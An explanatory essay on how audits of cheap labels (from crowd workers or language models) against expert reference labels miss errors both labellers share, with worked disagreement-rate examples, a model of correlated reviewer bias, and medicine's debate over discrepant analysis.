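# Errors that a cheap labeller and its expensive auditor share

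## How expensive labels are used to check cheap ones

A label is the answer that goes with an example in a dataset, such as "spam" for an email, "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or "hostile" for a comment. Developers of machine-learning systems fit a model to a large set of labelled examples, then score it by comparing its answers with the labels on other examples. Specialists rarely have time to label all of these examples, and few projects could pay them to do it. Most projects therefore get most of their labels from a cheap source, ask a specialist to relabel a sample, and treat each disagreement as an error in the cheap label.

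Comparing the two labels reveals an error when the cheap source is wrong and the specialist is right. When both give the same wrong label, the item counts as correct. The number of such items in a dataset is hard to establish because the standard way of finding wrong labels misses them.

### The two labellers

The cheap labeller is whatever low-cost process labels most of the items. For years that meant crowd workers, who are recruited through an online platform and paid by time or by task. Now it is often a language model that labels each item by following written instructions. Some pipelines use both. The reference labeller is the costly process whose labels are used to check the cheap ones. It is usually a domain expert, or sometimes several trained people who settle their differences by discussion. Practitioners often call the reference labels "gold" or "ground truth". The second name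 is misleading because ground truth, strictly, is the correct label, and a reference labeller may miss it.

Price is the main reason for using expensive labels only to check cheap ones. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid crowd workers $416 to judge whether 5,000 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, about 8 cents a comment. GPT-5.2, a commercial language model, labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. The gap depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts three crowd labels for one example at about £0.41. It puts a self-hosted model at no more than a quarter of a cent, but a top commercial model at about 36 cents, close to the crowd's price.

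Expert labels are expensive, and few people can supply them. For *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon wanted hundreds of labelled examples for every combination of product category, attribute and language. That comes to millions of labels, and they ruled out human labelling on cost alone. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* reports a range of conditions in which training on many cheap labels and some good ones gives higher accuracy at lower cost than training on either kind alone.

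### The audit, step by step

The auditor first draws a sample. In *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, a language model rated how well songs fit queries on a scale from 0 to 3, and the team used the textbook formula for estimating a proportion to decide how many ratings to check. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 385 items after rounding up, regardless of the dataset's size. Methods that recompute the margin after each check can require a similar number of checks on very large datasets. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), the median run reached its target precision after 281 checks in a population of 301,353 words and punctuation marks from news text. That paper counts as an error any difference between the submitted tag and the tag in a corrected edition of the same data.

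Next the reference labeller relabels the sample, either blind or with the cheap label in view. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and the expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. Reviewers in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) instead read an AI agent's labels and its stated reasons for 318 records, then added or removed labels. Because the reviewers started from the agent's labels, the study treats the resulting precision (the share of the agent's labels that the reviewers kept) as an upper bound.

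The auditor then counts disagreements. The result may be a percentage or a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance given how often each labeller uses each label.

When two labels disagree on an item with a single correct answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Someone, often a third person, then decides, and does not always side with the reference labeller. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which language models and a dataset's original annotators differed. Most were model errors, but a significant portion were mistakes by the annotators. An audit can therefore correct its own reference labels, but only on items where the cheap labeller contradicted them.

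The last step is to use the findings, either to correct the estimated error rate or to rewrite the rules that produced the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), written for social scientists, gives an example of the second. A language model scored how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. On ten conversations, it matched the expert three times and scored one point too high the other seven. Its stated reasons showed that it was also giving credit for measurable and actionable goals, which the scoring rules did not ask for. After several revisions of the instructions, agreement rose from 0.222 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect.

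Fang and colleagues note that their example does not assess the quality of the expert's labels. The procedure gives no one a reason to reread the three matches. They warn elsewhere that gold labels may contain errors, but the symptom they describe is apparent disagreement with the model. A disagreement-based audit counts or investigates only the items on which the two labellers differ.

### A pipeline from 2026

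*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for finding faulty steps in a model's reasoning about a sound recording, such as a claim that a dog barks when the recording has no dog in it. It contains 3,872 traces, each one model's written-out reasoning on one question. Each of the 23,497 steps in these traces needed a label of correct or incorrect, and each faulty step also needed one of six error types.

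Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, did the first round of labelling. Zhao and colleagues chose models from different families on purpose, since two similar models might make the same systematic mistake. They then sorted the traces by how well the two sets of labels matched:

| Labels from the two models | What people did next |
|---|---|
| Match on every step and error type | Two reviewers spot-checked a random 200 traces |
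| Differ slightly | Two people labelled every trace independently; a third settled conflicts |
| Differ substantially | The team discarded poor traces, then followed the same procedure as for slight differences |

In the spot check, two reviewers from the research team had over 95% agreement with each other on which steps were wrong and over 85% on the type of error. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that labels are reliable when the models agree on them. But the reviewers' agreement shows that they applied the protocol alike. Judging the models' labels would require knowing how often the reviewers overturned those on which the models had agreed.

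Parts of the set-up could also steer the models and reviewers to the same label. All of them were given the correct final answer to each question. The models were also told to listen again before marking a hearing error and, if still uncertain, to prefer "correct". Suppose a trace bases its answer on a faint violin that is not in the recording, and neither model can tell whether the violin is there. If both follow the instruction, they return "correct" and the trace passes.

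Scarinci and colleagues used a check on agreements to revise their estimate of label accuracy. A program generated product descriptions, each with a cheap label giving a verdict on one stated attribute (correct, incorrect or unknown). A panel of 21 judges, made up of seven language models with three prompts each, voted on the same question. The vote matched the original label on 11,310 of 12,726 products, and the team accepted these without human review. An expert decided the other 1,416. An expert then reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Based on that result, the team lowered its estimate of the original labels' accuracy from 92.6% to 90.5%, and estimated the accuracy of the released dataset, after the expert's corrections, at 97.9%.

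So a spot check on agreements finds mistakes that two machine labellers share, but only if the person checking does not make the same mistakes. The 97.9% figure assumes that the expert is always right. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of a software vulnerability benchmark in which reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 undisputed labels without seeing the earlier verdicts and changed two. The paper extrapolates to about 12 wrong labels in the 1,400, but declines to call that an upper bound and notes that it leaves out error in the human judgments.

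### What a shared error is

A shared error is an item to which both labellers give the same wrong label. Two other things look like it.

One kind of error is a random slip. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates such slips from an annotator's stable leanings and from the difficulty of the item itself. In its example, an annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then marks it false on a second pass because of tiredness or distraction. Two people seldom slip on the same item, so most slips show up as disagreements, and collecting more labels averages them out. Two slips can coincide and produce a shared error, but such errors form no pattern. A shared blind spot is more serious, because it is a kind of item on which the same labellers keep making shared errors, however often they look.

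The other is the item that both labellers get wrong in different ways. This requires at least three possible labels, because with only two, both wrong labels would be the same. In the Amazon figures, the expert found the original label wrong on 946 of the disputed products and the judges' vote right on 786 of those. On the other 160, the generating program and the judges were both wrong but disagreed, so all 160 reached the expert.

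Agreement measures consistency, so two labellers who make the same mistake will still agree. Kappa corrects for matches due to chance but not for those due to a shared mistake, because its calculation doesn't use the correct label. Even so, high agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations on 25 of 626 records of AI agents at work. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of judgments and with one another on 92.6%, and the paper concludes that the quality of the annotations is comparable to the level of agreement among experts. Excellent labels would produce those figures, but so would a mistake shared by the model and all three experts.

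Agreement between labellers is strong evidence of correctness if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given true label, an error by one does not change the probability that the other errs. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) give an example where this assumption fails. A labeller comparing two answers wrongly picks the longer one, and two more judges who also favour length approve the choice in turn. Anyone who treats the approvals as independent becomes more confident with each one, although they reflect only the same preference for length.

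There is still some reason to trust agreement, because the items on which labellers agree are probably easier. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* appears to rely on this when it speculates that errors among such items are very rare or nonexistent. In the TikTok study, the expert matched the crowd on 96.3% of the comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously, against 88.3% overall. That fits with the unanimous comments being easier, but experts would also agree with the crowd on items that everyone gets wrong in the same way.

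### Why both would make the same mistake

**The reference labeller sees the cheap answer.** Suppose a bookkeeper is checking receipts that software has already sorted. The software has put a taxi fare under "meals", and she clicks "confirm", although she would have written "travel" on a blank form. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and it can lead the person to repeat the machine's error. Some workflows allow this by design. Fang and colleagues list one way to save time in which a strong language model drafts the gold labels and people verify them afterwards.

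A cheap labeller and its expensive auditor can make the same errors because they draw on the same training, guidelines or evidence. Two pupils who learn history from a textbook with a misprinted date may write the same wrong year in an exam, even though neither sees the other's paper. Hiding each labeller's answers from the other doesn't prevent this kind of error. Labelling projects often have a shared source of this kind. Hakimi and colleagues gave the model the same guidelines, word for word, as their human annotators. This made the comparison fair, but any flaw in the guidelines would affect both. When one AI system checks another, the shared source may be the training itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the concern that AI agents doing safety research may produce more correlated outputs than human researchers because the agents share weights, data and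 training processes.

**Some items mislead everyone.** A photograph shows a bowl of fruit in which one apple is made of wax. A crowd worker labels it "apple", and so does a botanist who had no contact with the crowd worker, followed different instructions and knows far more about apples. They make the same error because the photograph lacks the information needed to tell wax from fruit, so a second botanist with the same photograph would do no better.

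## Why agreement cannot reveal errors both labellers make

A crowd worker and a botanist both labelled a photograph of a wax apple "apple". An auditor who compares the two labels will record a match, just as they would if the apple were real, so the match cannot reveal that both labels are wrong.

A disagreement-based audit cannot detect errors where both labellers give an item the same wrong label. The audit relies on a table that counts how many items received each pairing of a cheap label with a reference label. The table does not include true labels, so if the true labels of any items on which the labellers agree were different, the counts would stay the same. So would every statistic computed from them, including kappa.

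When two labellers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But Corrada-Emmanuel notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) that complete agreement doesn't rule out any possible evaluation of the two labellers. Both might have scored 100%, or both zero. An auditor who finds no disagreements may still have good reason to trust the labels, but that reason comes from evidence other than the comparison of labels.

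### The disagreement rate with two possible labels

Suppose that every comment in a dataset is either hostile or not hostile. Let c be the share of comments that the cheap labeller gets wrong, r the share that the reference labeller gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. With only two labels, two wrong answers must match, so the labellers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The cheap labeller alone is wrong on c − s of the comments, and the reference labeller alone on r − s. The disagreement rate d is the sum:

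d = (c − s) + (r − s) = c + r − 2s

The audit is meant to measure the cheap labeller's error rate, c, but it reports d, the rate at which the cheap labeller and the reference labeller disagree. Let r be the reference labeller's error rate and s the rate at which both are wrong. When only the reference labeller is wrong, the audit counts an error that the cheap labeller did not make, which adds r − s. When both are wrong, the audit misses a real error, which subtracts s. Whatever the value of c, the audit therefore understates it exactly when s is larger than r − s, that is, when more than half of the reference labeller's errors are shared.

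If exactly half of the errors are shared, the two mistakes cancel. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives the same relation in terms of accuracy and agreement, and gives an example with four items, in which two classifiers each get two items wrong and share one error. They agree on half of the items, and each is right on half, so the agreement rate happens to equal the accuracy. Yet both are wrong on one of the two items on which they agree. An audit can therefore report the correct error rate and still leave wrong labels among the items on which the labeller and auditor agree, which nobody will reread.

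### Ten thousand comments

For example, a cheap labeller might get 1,000 of 10,000 comments wrong. A reference labeller relabels all 10,000 and gets 400 wrong, including 300 that the cheap labeller also got wrong. That leaves 700 comments on which only the cheap labeller is wrong and 100 on which only the reference labeller is wrong. The auditor counts 800 disagreements and reports an error rate of 8%, when the cheap labeller's true rate is 10%.

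A larger sample would not have helped, since the auditor in this example checked every comment. A small sample can even be less misleading. If the auditor had checked only 385 comments and found 8% disagreement, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval would include the true rate of 10%. Past roughly 700 comments, the margin drops below two points, and an interval centred on 8% no longer includes the true rate.

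A careful auditor would send the 800 disagreements to a resolver, a third judge who settles them (in medicine, this procedure is called discrepant analysis). Suppose the resolver never makes a mistake. The resolver finds the cheap labeller wrong on 700 comments and the reference labeller wrong on 100, so the auditor now reports a cheap error rate of 7%. This is further from the true rate of 10% than the unresolved figure of 8%. The 100 correct labels that had been counted as cheap errors were partly offsetting the 300 errors both labellers made, and the resolver corrected only the first group. The reference labeller's apparent error rate is now 1%, a quarter of the real one. After the auditor has corrected every disputed label, the dataset still contains 300 wrong labels, and the audit gives no sign of them.

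The auditor cannot work back from these results to the number of shared errors, because other numbers would have produced the same results:

| Shared errors | Cheap errors | Reference errors | Disagreements | Cheap errors found by the resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 100 | 800 | 700 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 800 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 800 | 700 |

The counts in the last two columns provide no evidence against the last row. Someone who thinks highly of the reference labeller will find that row absurd, and may well be right, but their judgement is based on their opinion of the labeller.

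### If the errors were independent

Suppose instead that the two labellers have the same error rates, 10% and 4%, but that their errors fall on the same comments only by chance. The cheap labeller would then be wrong on 10% of the reference labeller's 400 errors, giving 40 shared errors instead of 300. The cheap labeller alone would be wrong on 960 comments and the reference labeller alone on 360, so they would disagree on 1,320 comments and the auditor would report an error rate of 13.2%. In general, independent errors make s equal to c × r, and the audit then overstates c by r(1 − 2c), which is positive as long as the cheap labeller is right more than half the time. Here the perfect resolver would improve the estimate, from 13.2% to 9.6%.

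Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated both situations with a classifier that was right on 80% of cases and a reference that was right on 90%. The classifier's apparent accuracy was 90% when it repeated every one of the reference's errors, and 74% when the errors were independent. Both figures follow from the formula for d.

Overall accuracy hides how much shared errors can distort the results for a rare category. In one of Foody's simulations, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive. The classifier flags 260 cases and is right about 80 of them, a precision of 31%. The reference wrongly labels 90 negative cases as positive, and the classifier flags the same 90. Those cases count as correct, so 170 of the 260 flags look right and the apparent precision is 65%. A more extreme simulation used a classifier no better than a coin toss and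 a reference with 30% error, all of it shared. The classifier scored up to 0.65 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where a coin toss should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1.

It is also not safe to assume that labellers are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the ten language-model judges in their main set provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

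The figure of 40 shared errors depends on the labellers' errors being independent across the whole dataset, whereas conditional independence requires this only among comments with the same true label. The two conditions give different results when one category is hard for both labellers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are truly hostile. The cheap labeller misses 800 of them and wrongly flags 200 harmless comments. The reference labeller misses 350 and wrongly flags 50. The totals are still 1,000 and 400 errors. If the labellers err independently within each category, they will both miss about 280 hostile comments and both wrongly flag about one harmless comment. That makes about 281 shared errors and 838 disagreements, so the audit understates the cheap labeller's error rate even though conditional independence holds.

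*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for overlooking this and multiplying the two overall error rates. Under conditional independence, the audit can understate c only if the cheap labeller gets more than half of some category wrong. For example, a labeller that rarely uses the "hostile" label could easily mislabel most hostile items while looking accurate overall.

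### How much the error rates pin down

If an auditor somehow knew both error rates, they would put limits on s. Shared errors cannot outnumber either labeller's errors, and if the two error rates add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable:

max(0, c + r − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(c, r)

In the example, s can be anywhere from 0 to 4%, or 0 to 400 comments, and the number of disagreements falls from 1,400 to 600 as s rises. With error rates fixed at 10% and 4%, the audit result could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 14%, depending only on which comments each labeller gets wrong.

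An auditor is more likely to know d and have a rough idea of r. Rearranging the formula gives c = d − r + 2s. Across all the values of s that the data allow, c ranges from |d − r| to d + r (as long as d + r is no more than 1). If the labellers disagree on 8% of items and the reference labeller is wrong on 4%, the cheap labeller's error rate could be anything from 4% to 12%.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, works out the tightest possible limits of this kind for medical tests, separately for sick and healthy patients. In one example, the new test and the reference test disagree on 10% of patients, and the reference test is right 90% of the time in both groups. The new test's true accuracy in each group could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If it is 100% in both groups, every disagreement is the reference test's error. A study that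 treats the reference test as correct can never reach that conclusion.

Obradović then assumes what he calls a tendency to wrongly agree, meaning that when the reference test is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. This is plausible for two tests that use the same swab, because a swab that missed the virus will mislead both. The range then shrinks to 80–90%, and the apparent accuracy of 90% becomes the best case. The same reasoning applies to the comments. An auditor who thinks the two labellers share at least half of the reference labeller's errors, perhaps because both worked from the same flawed guidelines, can read the reported 8% as a minimum, with 12% as the maximum.

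All of this requires a value for r, but measuring the reference labeller's errors requires a better reference, which raises the original problem again. Obradović acknowledges this regress and looks to other kinds of evidence to escape it, such as autopsies and patients' responses to treatment. Labelling projects sometimes have comparable evidence, but for many categories, including hostility, none exists.

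### More than two labels

With three or more labels, the formula needs a term for items that the two labellers get wrong in different ways, like the 160 products in the Amazon audit. Let u be the share of such items. They count as disagreements, so the formula becomes:

d = c + r − 2s − u

The audit still understates c exactly when shared errors outnumber the items that only the reference labeller gets wrong, but shared errors no longer have to be a majority of the reference labeller's errors. Suppose the reference labeller makes 400 errors: 150 are shared, meaning they match the cheap labeller's wrong label, 150 fall on items where the cheap labeller chose a different wrong label, and 100 fall on items where the cheap labeller was right. If the cheap labeller makes 1,000 errors, the two labellers disagree on 950 items. The audit therefore counts 950 errors instead of 1,000, although fewer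 than half of the reference labeller's errors are shared.

When there are more possible labels, two labellers who are both wrong are less likely to match by chance. In the independent version of the 10,000-comment example, both labellers are wrong on 40 items. With five possible labels, and every wrong label equally likely, they would match on only about 10 of those. But wrong labels are rarely equally likely. Someone fooled by a wax apple will write "apple", not "pear". More labels therefore protect well against random errors that happen to match, but do little about a shared blind spot that leads both labellers to the same wrong answer.

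### Counting the unknowns

A quantity is identifiable if the observed data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Counting shows that the error rates of two labellers are not identifiable from their labels.

With two labellers and two possible labels, the auditor's table has four cells. Their shares add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.

Even under conditional independence, explaining those frequencies takes five numbers: the share of comments that are truly hostile, and each labeller's error rates on hostile and on harmless comments. Without conditional independence, it takes seven. These are the share of truly hostile comments and, for each of the two true labels, three numbers describing how the comments divide among the four cells, since the four shares must sum to one.

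Three frequencies cannot determine five unknowns, let alone seven. This also explains Obradović's results. If the reference labeller's two error rates are known and conditional independence holds, the five unknowns drop to three, and earlier medical statisticians showed that the new test's accuracy then has a single solution. Without conditional independence, there are five unknowns again, so he gets a range for the test's accuracy.

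Adding more labellers does not by itself reveal shared errors, because each new labeller may share errors with the others. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts an error rate for every classifier, every pair, every trio and so on. Its 13 classifiers have 8,191 such rates, more than the number of available equations. It reduces these to 13 by assuming that the classifiers are all independent. Latent class models, which infer error rates from patterns of agreement among several labellers, also need an assumption about how the errors are related.

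### Asking for another review

An auditor who distrusts one match might ask more reviewers, one after another, to confirm the label. Yang and colleagues, whose example of judges who prefer longer answers appeared earlier, built a mathematical model of the value of such reviews.

In the model, a platform holds a label for an item and asks reviewers whether it is right. Each reviewer answers "pass" or "fail" without seeing earlier answers. The platform does not know whether the label is correct, and it does not know whether a shared bias towards that label is active for this item. If the bias is active, it stays active for every review. Two numbers determine how often reviewers pass the label. The first, w, is the strength of the correctness signal, meaning how well a reviewer tells a right label from a wrong one when there is no bias. The second, written β here, is the strength of the bias.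 The log-odds of a pass are +w for a correct label and −w for a wrong one, plus β if the bias is active. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance.) With w = 1 and β = 2, the chance that a reviewer passes the label is:

| Held label | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 95% |
| Wrong | 27% | 73% |

A platform that ignores the bias treats each review as independent evidence. Every pass adds w to its log-odds that the label is correct, and every fail subtracts w. When the label is wrong and the bias is active, the result depends on whether the bias, β, is stronger than the reviewers' ability to recognise a right answer, w. If β is greater than w, reviewers pass the label more than half the time, so passes outnumber fails in the long run and the platform's probability that the label is correct approaches 1. Yang and colleagues prove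 this as their Lemma 1. With the numbers in the table, a platform that starts out 80% sure of a wrong label will be about 99.8% sure after ten reviews, if passes arrive at their average rate. If β is smaller than w, repeated review eventually exposes the error, even though the platform ignores the bias.

A platform that knows about the bias avoids false certainty, but it may not get to the truth. The table shows why. A correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias both pass 73% of the time, and no number of reviews can tell them apart. This happens when β is exactly 2w, which Yang and colleagues call the aliasing point. Their Proposition 1 describes what the platform ends up believing. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.8 that the label is right and 0.3 that the bias is active, and treats the two as unrelated. Before any reviews, it gives these probabilities to the four cases:

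- right label, no bias: 0.56
- right label, active bias: 0.24
- wrong label, no bias: 0.14
- wrong label, active bias: 0.06

As reviews accumulate and 73% of them pass the label, the platform can rule out the cases that would have produced pass rates of 95% or 27%. The remaining two cases keep their original ratio of 0.56 to 0.06, so the probability that the label is right settles at about 90%, however many more reviewers the platform consults. But the label is wrong, and the platform has become more confident in it, moving from 80% to 90%, even though its model of the reviewers is fully correct. If the platform had initially put the chance of bias at 50%, its confidence would have ended at 80%, and with a higher initial estimate it would have ended lower. The final answer depends on how common the platform took the bias to be before the first review, and the reviews cannot correct that guess.

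In practice, β is unlikely to equal 2w exactly, but near-ties also cause trouble. As β approaches 2w, the information in each review shrinks with the square of the gap between them. If β were 2.2 instead of 2, the platform would need roughly 600 reviews, on average, to bring the odds from 0.56 against 0.06 down to even, and it would also have to know w and β precisely.

Sometimes the platform can learn more by having someone label the item afresh, and comparing the result with the label it holds, than by asking for a review. By Proposition 2, at the aliasing point for reviews, a fresh label separates the two explanations on average unless its ratio of bias to signal equals that of the reviews. In one of Yang and colleagues' numerical examples, fresh labelling has a signal of 1.2 and a bias of 0.8. A fresh label then agrees with a correct, unbiased label 77% of the time and with a wrong, biased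 one 40% of the time. If the bias had been 2.4, both figures would have been 77%, and the fresh label would have been no more useful than another review.

### How well the model does on data

Yang and colleagues built a method called JABER on this model. At each step it decides whether to accept the label, pay for a review or a fresh label, send the item to an arbiter, or leave it unresolved. It aims to minimise expected loss, which includes the cost of checking and a penalty for wrong or unresolved labels.

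Most of the method's measured gains come from data simulated from its own model, with the parameters supplied. Across 25 such configurations, with a heavy penalty for wrong labels, it cut expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracks correctness and bias separately. That version goes wrong because it does not track how the two are connected. For example, a 50% chance that the label is right and a 50% chance of bias could mean that the label is either "right and unbiased" or "wrong and biased", which reviews cannot separate at the aliasing point. The same probabilities could also mean "right and biased" or "wrong and unbiased", which reviews separate easily.

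The comparison between JABER and a version that ignores bias is more relevant to false agreement. In one simulated setting with a heavy penalty, the version that ignores bias accepted a wrong label in 15.2% of cases, against 4.5% for JABER. With a lighter penalty, JABER accepted more wrong labels than the other version (26.4% against 22.1%) because it estimated that further checking would cost more than it was worth. A method can therefore have a lower loss and still accept more wrong labels.

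Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with real language models on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to be checked against Wikipedia. They used 40 claims, gave eight of them a wrong starting label, and wrote a background account for each claim that could mislead the models. The models that reviewed and relabelled claims were given this account, while the arbiter, a different model, retrieved its own evidence without it. JABER made no errors, but neither did four of the seven methods in the main comparison. The version that ignored bias made one. Sending every claim to the arbiter also produced no errors but cost about three times as much, so JABER's benefit was mainly the money it saved.

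The fresh label was wrong for one of these claims, which stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the starting label, "refuted", was correct. The background account gave the date as 22 September. The reviewer and the fresh labeller both read the account and supported the false claim, and the platform switched to the wrong label, with an estimated 76% chance that it was right. Only the arbiter, which had not read the account, restored the correct label. The researchers had planted the shared error and kept the arbiter away from it, so this example demonstrates that the method can use an unbiased check when one exists, but provides little evidence of how often one exists.

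The existing judgment records that Yang and colleagues analysed are more informative on that point, even though JABER gains less on them. LLMBar, a dataset for comparing language models' judgments with human preferences, includes a set of deliberately misleading cases. On those, follow-up judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5%. These rates are very close to the aliasing point, and one more supporting judgment would raise an 80% belief that the choice is right to only about 80.1%. The gap was wider on other tasks. On LLMJudge, which covers the relevance of search results, support was about 17 percentage points higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones, so the follow-ups did help to find errors. They helped less in fixing them, because the replacement labels were wrong more often than the initial ones.

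## What medicine learned from comparing two imperfect tests

Medical laboratories face the same problem whenever a manufacturer releases a new test for an infection. They compare it with an established test, but the established test also makes mistakes, and the new one may repeat some of them. By the late 1990s, researchers were arguing over discrepant analysis, a popular method for handling this problem.

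### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a test that gives a positive or negative result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the test is positive. A test with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten people with the condition. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom the test is negative. For the comments in the previous section, a labeller's sensitivity is the share of truly hostile comments that it labels hostile.

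Calculating either number requires knowing who has the condition, and researchers often use the established test to decide. For chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, that test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Newer tests copy and detect the bacterium's genetic material, and they can find infections that culture misses. If researchers treat the culture result as the truth, they count each of those extra infections as a false positive.

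### Discrepant analysis and its critics

Discrepant analysis tries to correct this in four steps:

1. The laboratory runs both tests on every sample.
2. It runs a third test, the resolver, on samples for which the first two differ. In the version common for chlamydia, it retests only those that were positive on the new test and negative on culture.
3. Where the resolver contradicts the established test, the laboratory replaces the established result with the resolver's.
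4. It accepts all the other results as correct and recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have chlamydia. Culture detects 70 of them and never gives a false positive. The new test detects 90 and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 uninfected patients, so its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity 98%. If the two tests miss infections independently, both detect 63 infections, the new test alone detects 27, culture alone detects 7, and both miss 3.

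Measured against culture, the new test has a specificity of only 95.2%, because the 27 infections that it found and culture missed count as false positives. When a perfect resolver confirms all 27, the estimate returns to 98.0%. But the retesting also raises the sensitivity estimate from the correct 90% to 92.8%, because the revised results contain only 97 infections and leave out the three that both tests missed.

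The first row of this table gives those figures, and each of the others changes one assumption:

| Situation | Sensitivity against culture | Sensitivity after discrepant analysis | Specificity after discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, perfect resolver | 90.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Culture also flags 9 uninfected patients | 79.7% | 84.9% | 98.0% |
| Culture misses all 10 patients that the new test misses | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
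| Resolver wrongly confirms 12 of the new test's 18 false positives | 90.0% | 93.6% | 99.3% |

Green and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended the method. They found that under conditions typical for chlamydia testing, its bias in specificity was small and generally smaller than the bias from trusting culture alone. The first three rows fit that conclusion. Green and colleagues were less reassuring about sensitivity, because they found that the bias there depends critically on whether culture's specificity is perfect or slightly lower. In the second row, for example, nobody retests the nine uninfected patients whom culture flagged, because the new test was negative for them, so they count as infections that the new test missed. The sensitivity estimate is therefore about five points too low instead of about three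 points too high.

Hadgu, Miller and McAdam were among the critics of discrepant analysis. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) rejected the claim that the bias in specificity is negligible, and used a typical example from the published literature to argue that the method can substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu also objected on principle that a new test should have no part in deciding who is truly infected, whereas in discrepant analysis its result helps determine which samples are retested.

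The last two rows of the table show how the overestimates can arise. In the third row, the resolver is perfect, but it is never applied to the ten infected patients whom both tests missed, so the new test appears to detect every infection.

The problem in the fourth row is the resolver. Critics pointed out that laboratories often chose a resolver closely related to the new test, such as a second test that detects genetic material. If a trace of contamination can make both tests positive, the resolver will confirm some of the new test's false positives as infections, which raises both the new test's apparent sensitivity and its apparent specificity.

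The defence therefore holds for specificity when the resolver is accurate. It does little to address concerns about shared errors, because the patients whom both tests miss mainly affect sensitivity.

### The FDA's worked example

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before manufacturers may sell them, held an advisory meeting on the question in February 1998. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to use results that discrepant analysis has revised. The guidance is not legally binding. It includes an example with 220 patients, for whom a reference standard (the best available method of establishing whether someone has the condition) supplies the true answers:

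| New test | Established test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test detects the condition in 44 of the 51 patients who have it, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and correctly rules it out in 168 of the 169 who don't, a specificity of 99.4%. It makes eight errors in all, and the established test makes 15. Both tests are wrong about the same seven patients, missing six who have the condition and flagging one who doesn't.

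A manufacturer who uses the reference standard only to resolve disagreements between the two tests will retest nine patients. The new test is right about eight of them and the established test about one. After the manufacturer corrects the established test's eight errors, one disagreement remains, and agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. Someone who took the revised results as the truth would calculate a sensitivity of 97.8% (45 of 46) and a specificity of 100%. The FDA calls such calculations inappropriate.

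As with the 10,000 comments, using a perfect resolver made the estimate worse. The new test had made eight errors. Counting its disagreements gave a close estimate of nine, but after the retesting only one apparent error remained.

Agreement can only rise under this procedure, because it can turn disputed results into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the figure. In the example, coin flips would favor the new test for four or five of the nine disputed patients, which would raise agreement to about 98%.

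The FDA accepts that a resolver of this quality can show which test is right more often on disputed samples, but not by how much across all patients. Estimating sensitivity and specificity without bias also requires running the reference standard on at least some patients for whom the tests agreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of 209 articles, likewise says discrepant analysis is typically not recommended. The review found modified versions that retest some agreements, but it calls for more research on whether these remove enough of the bias.

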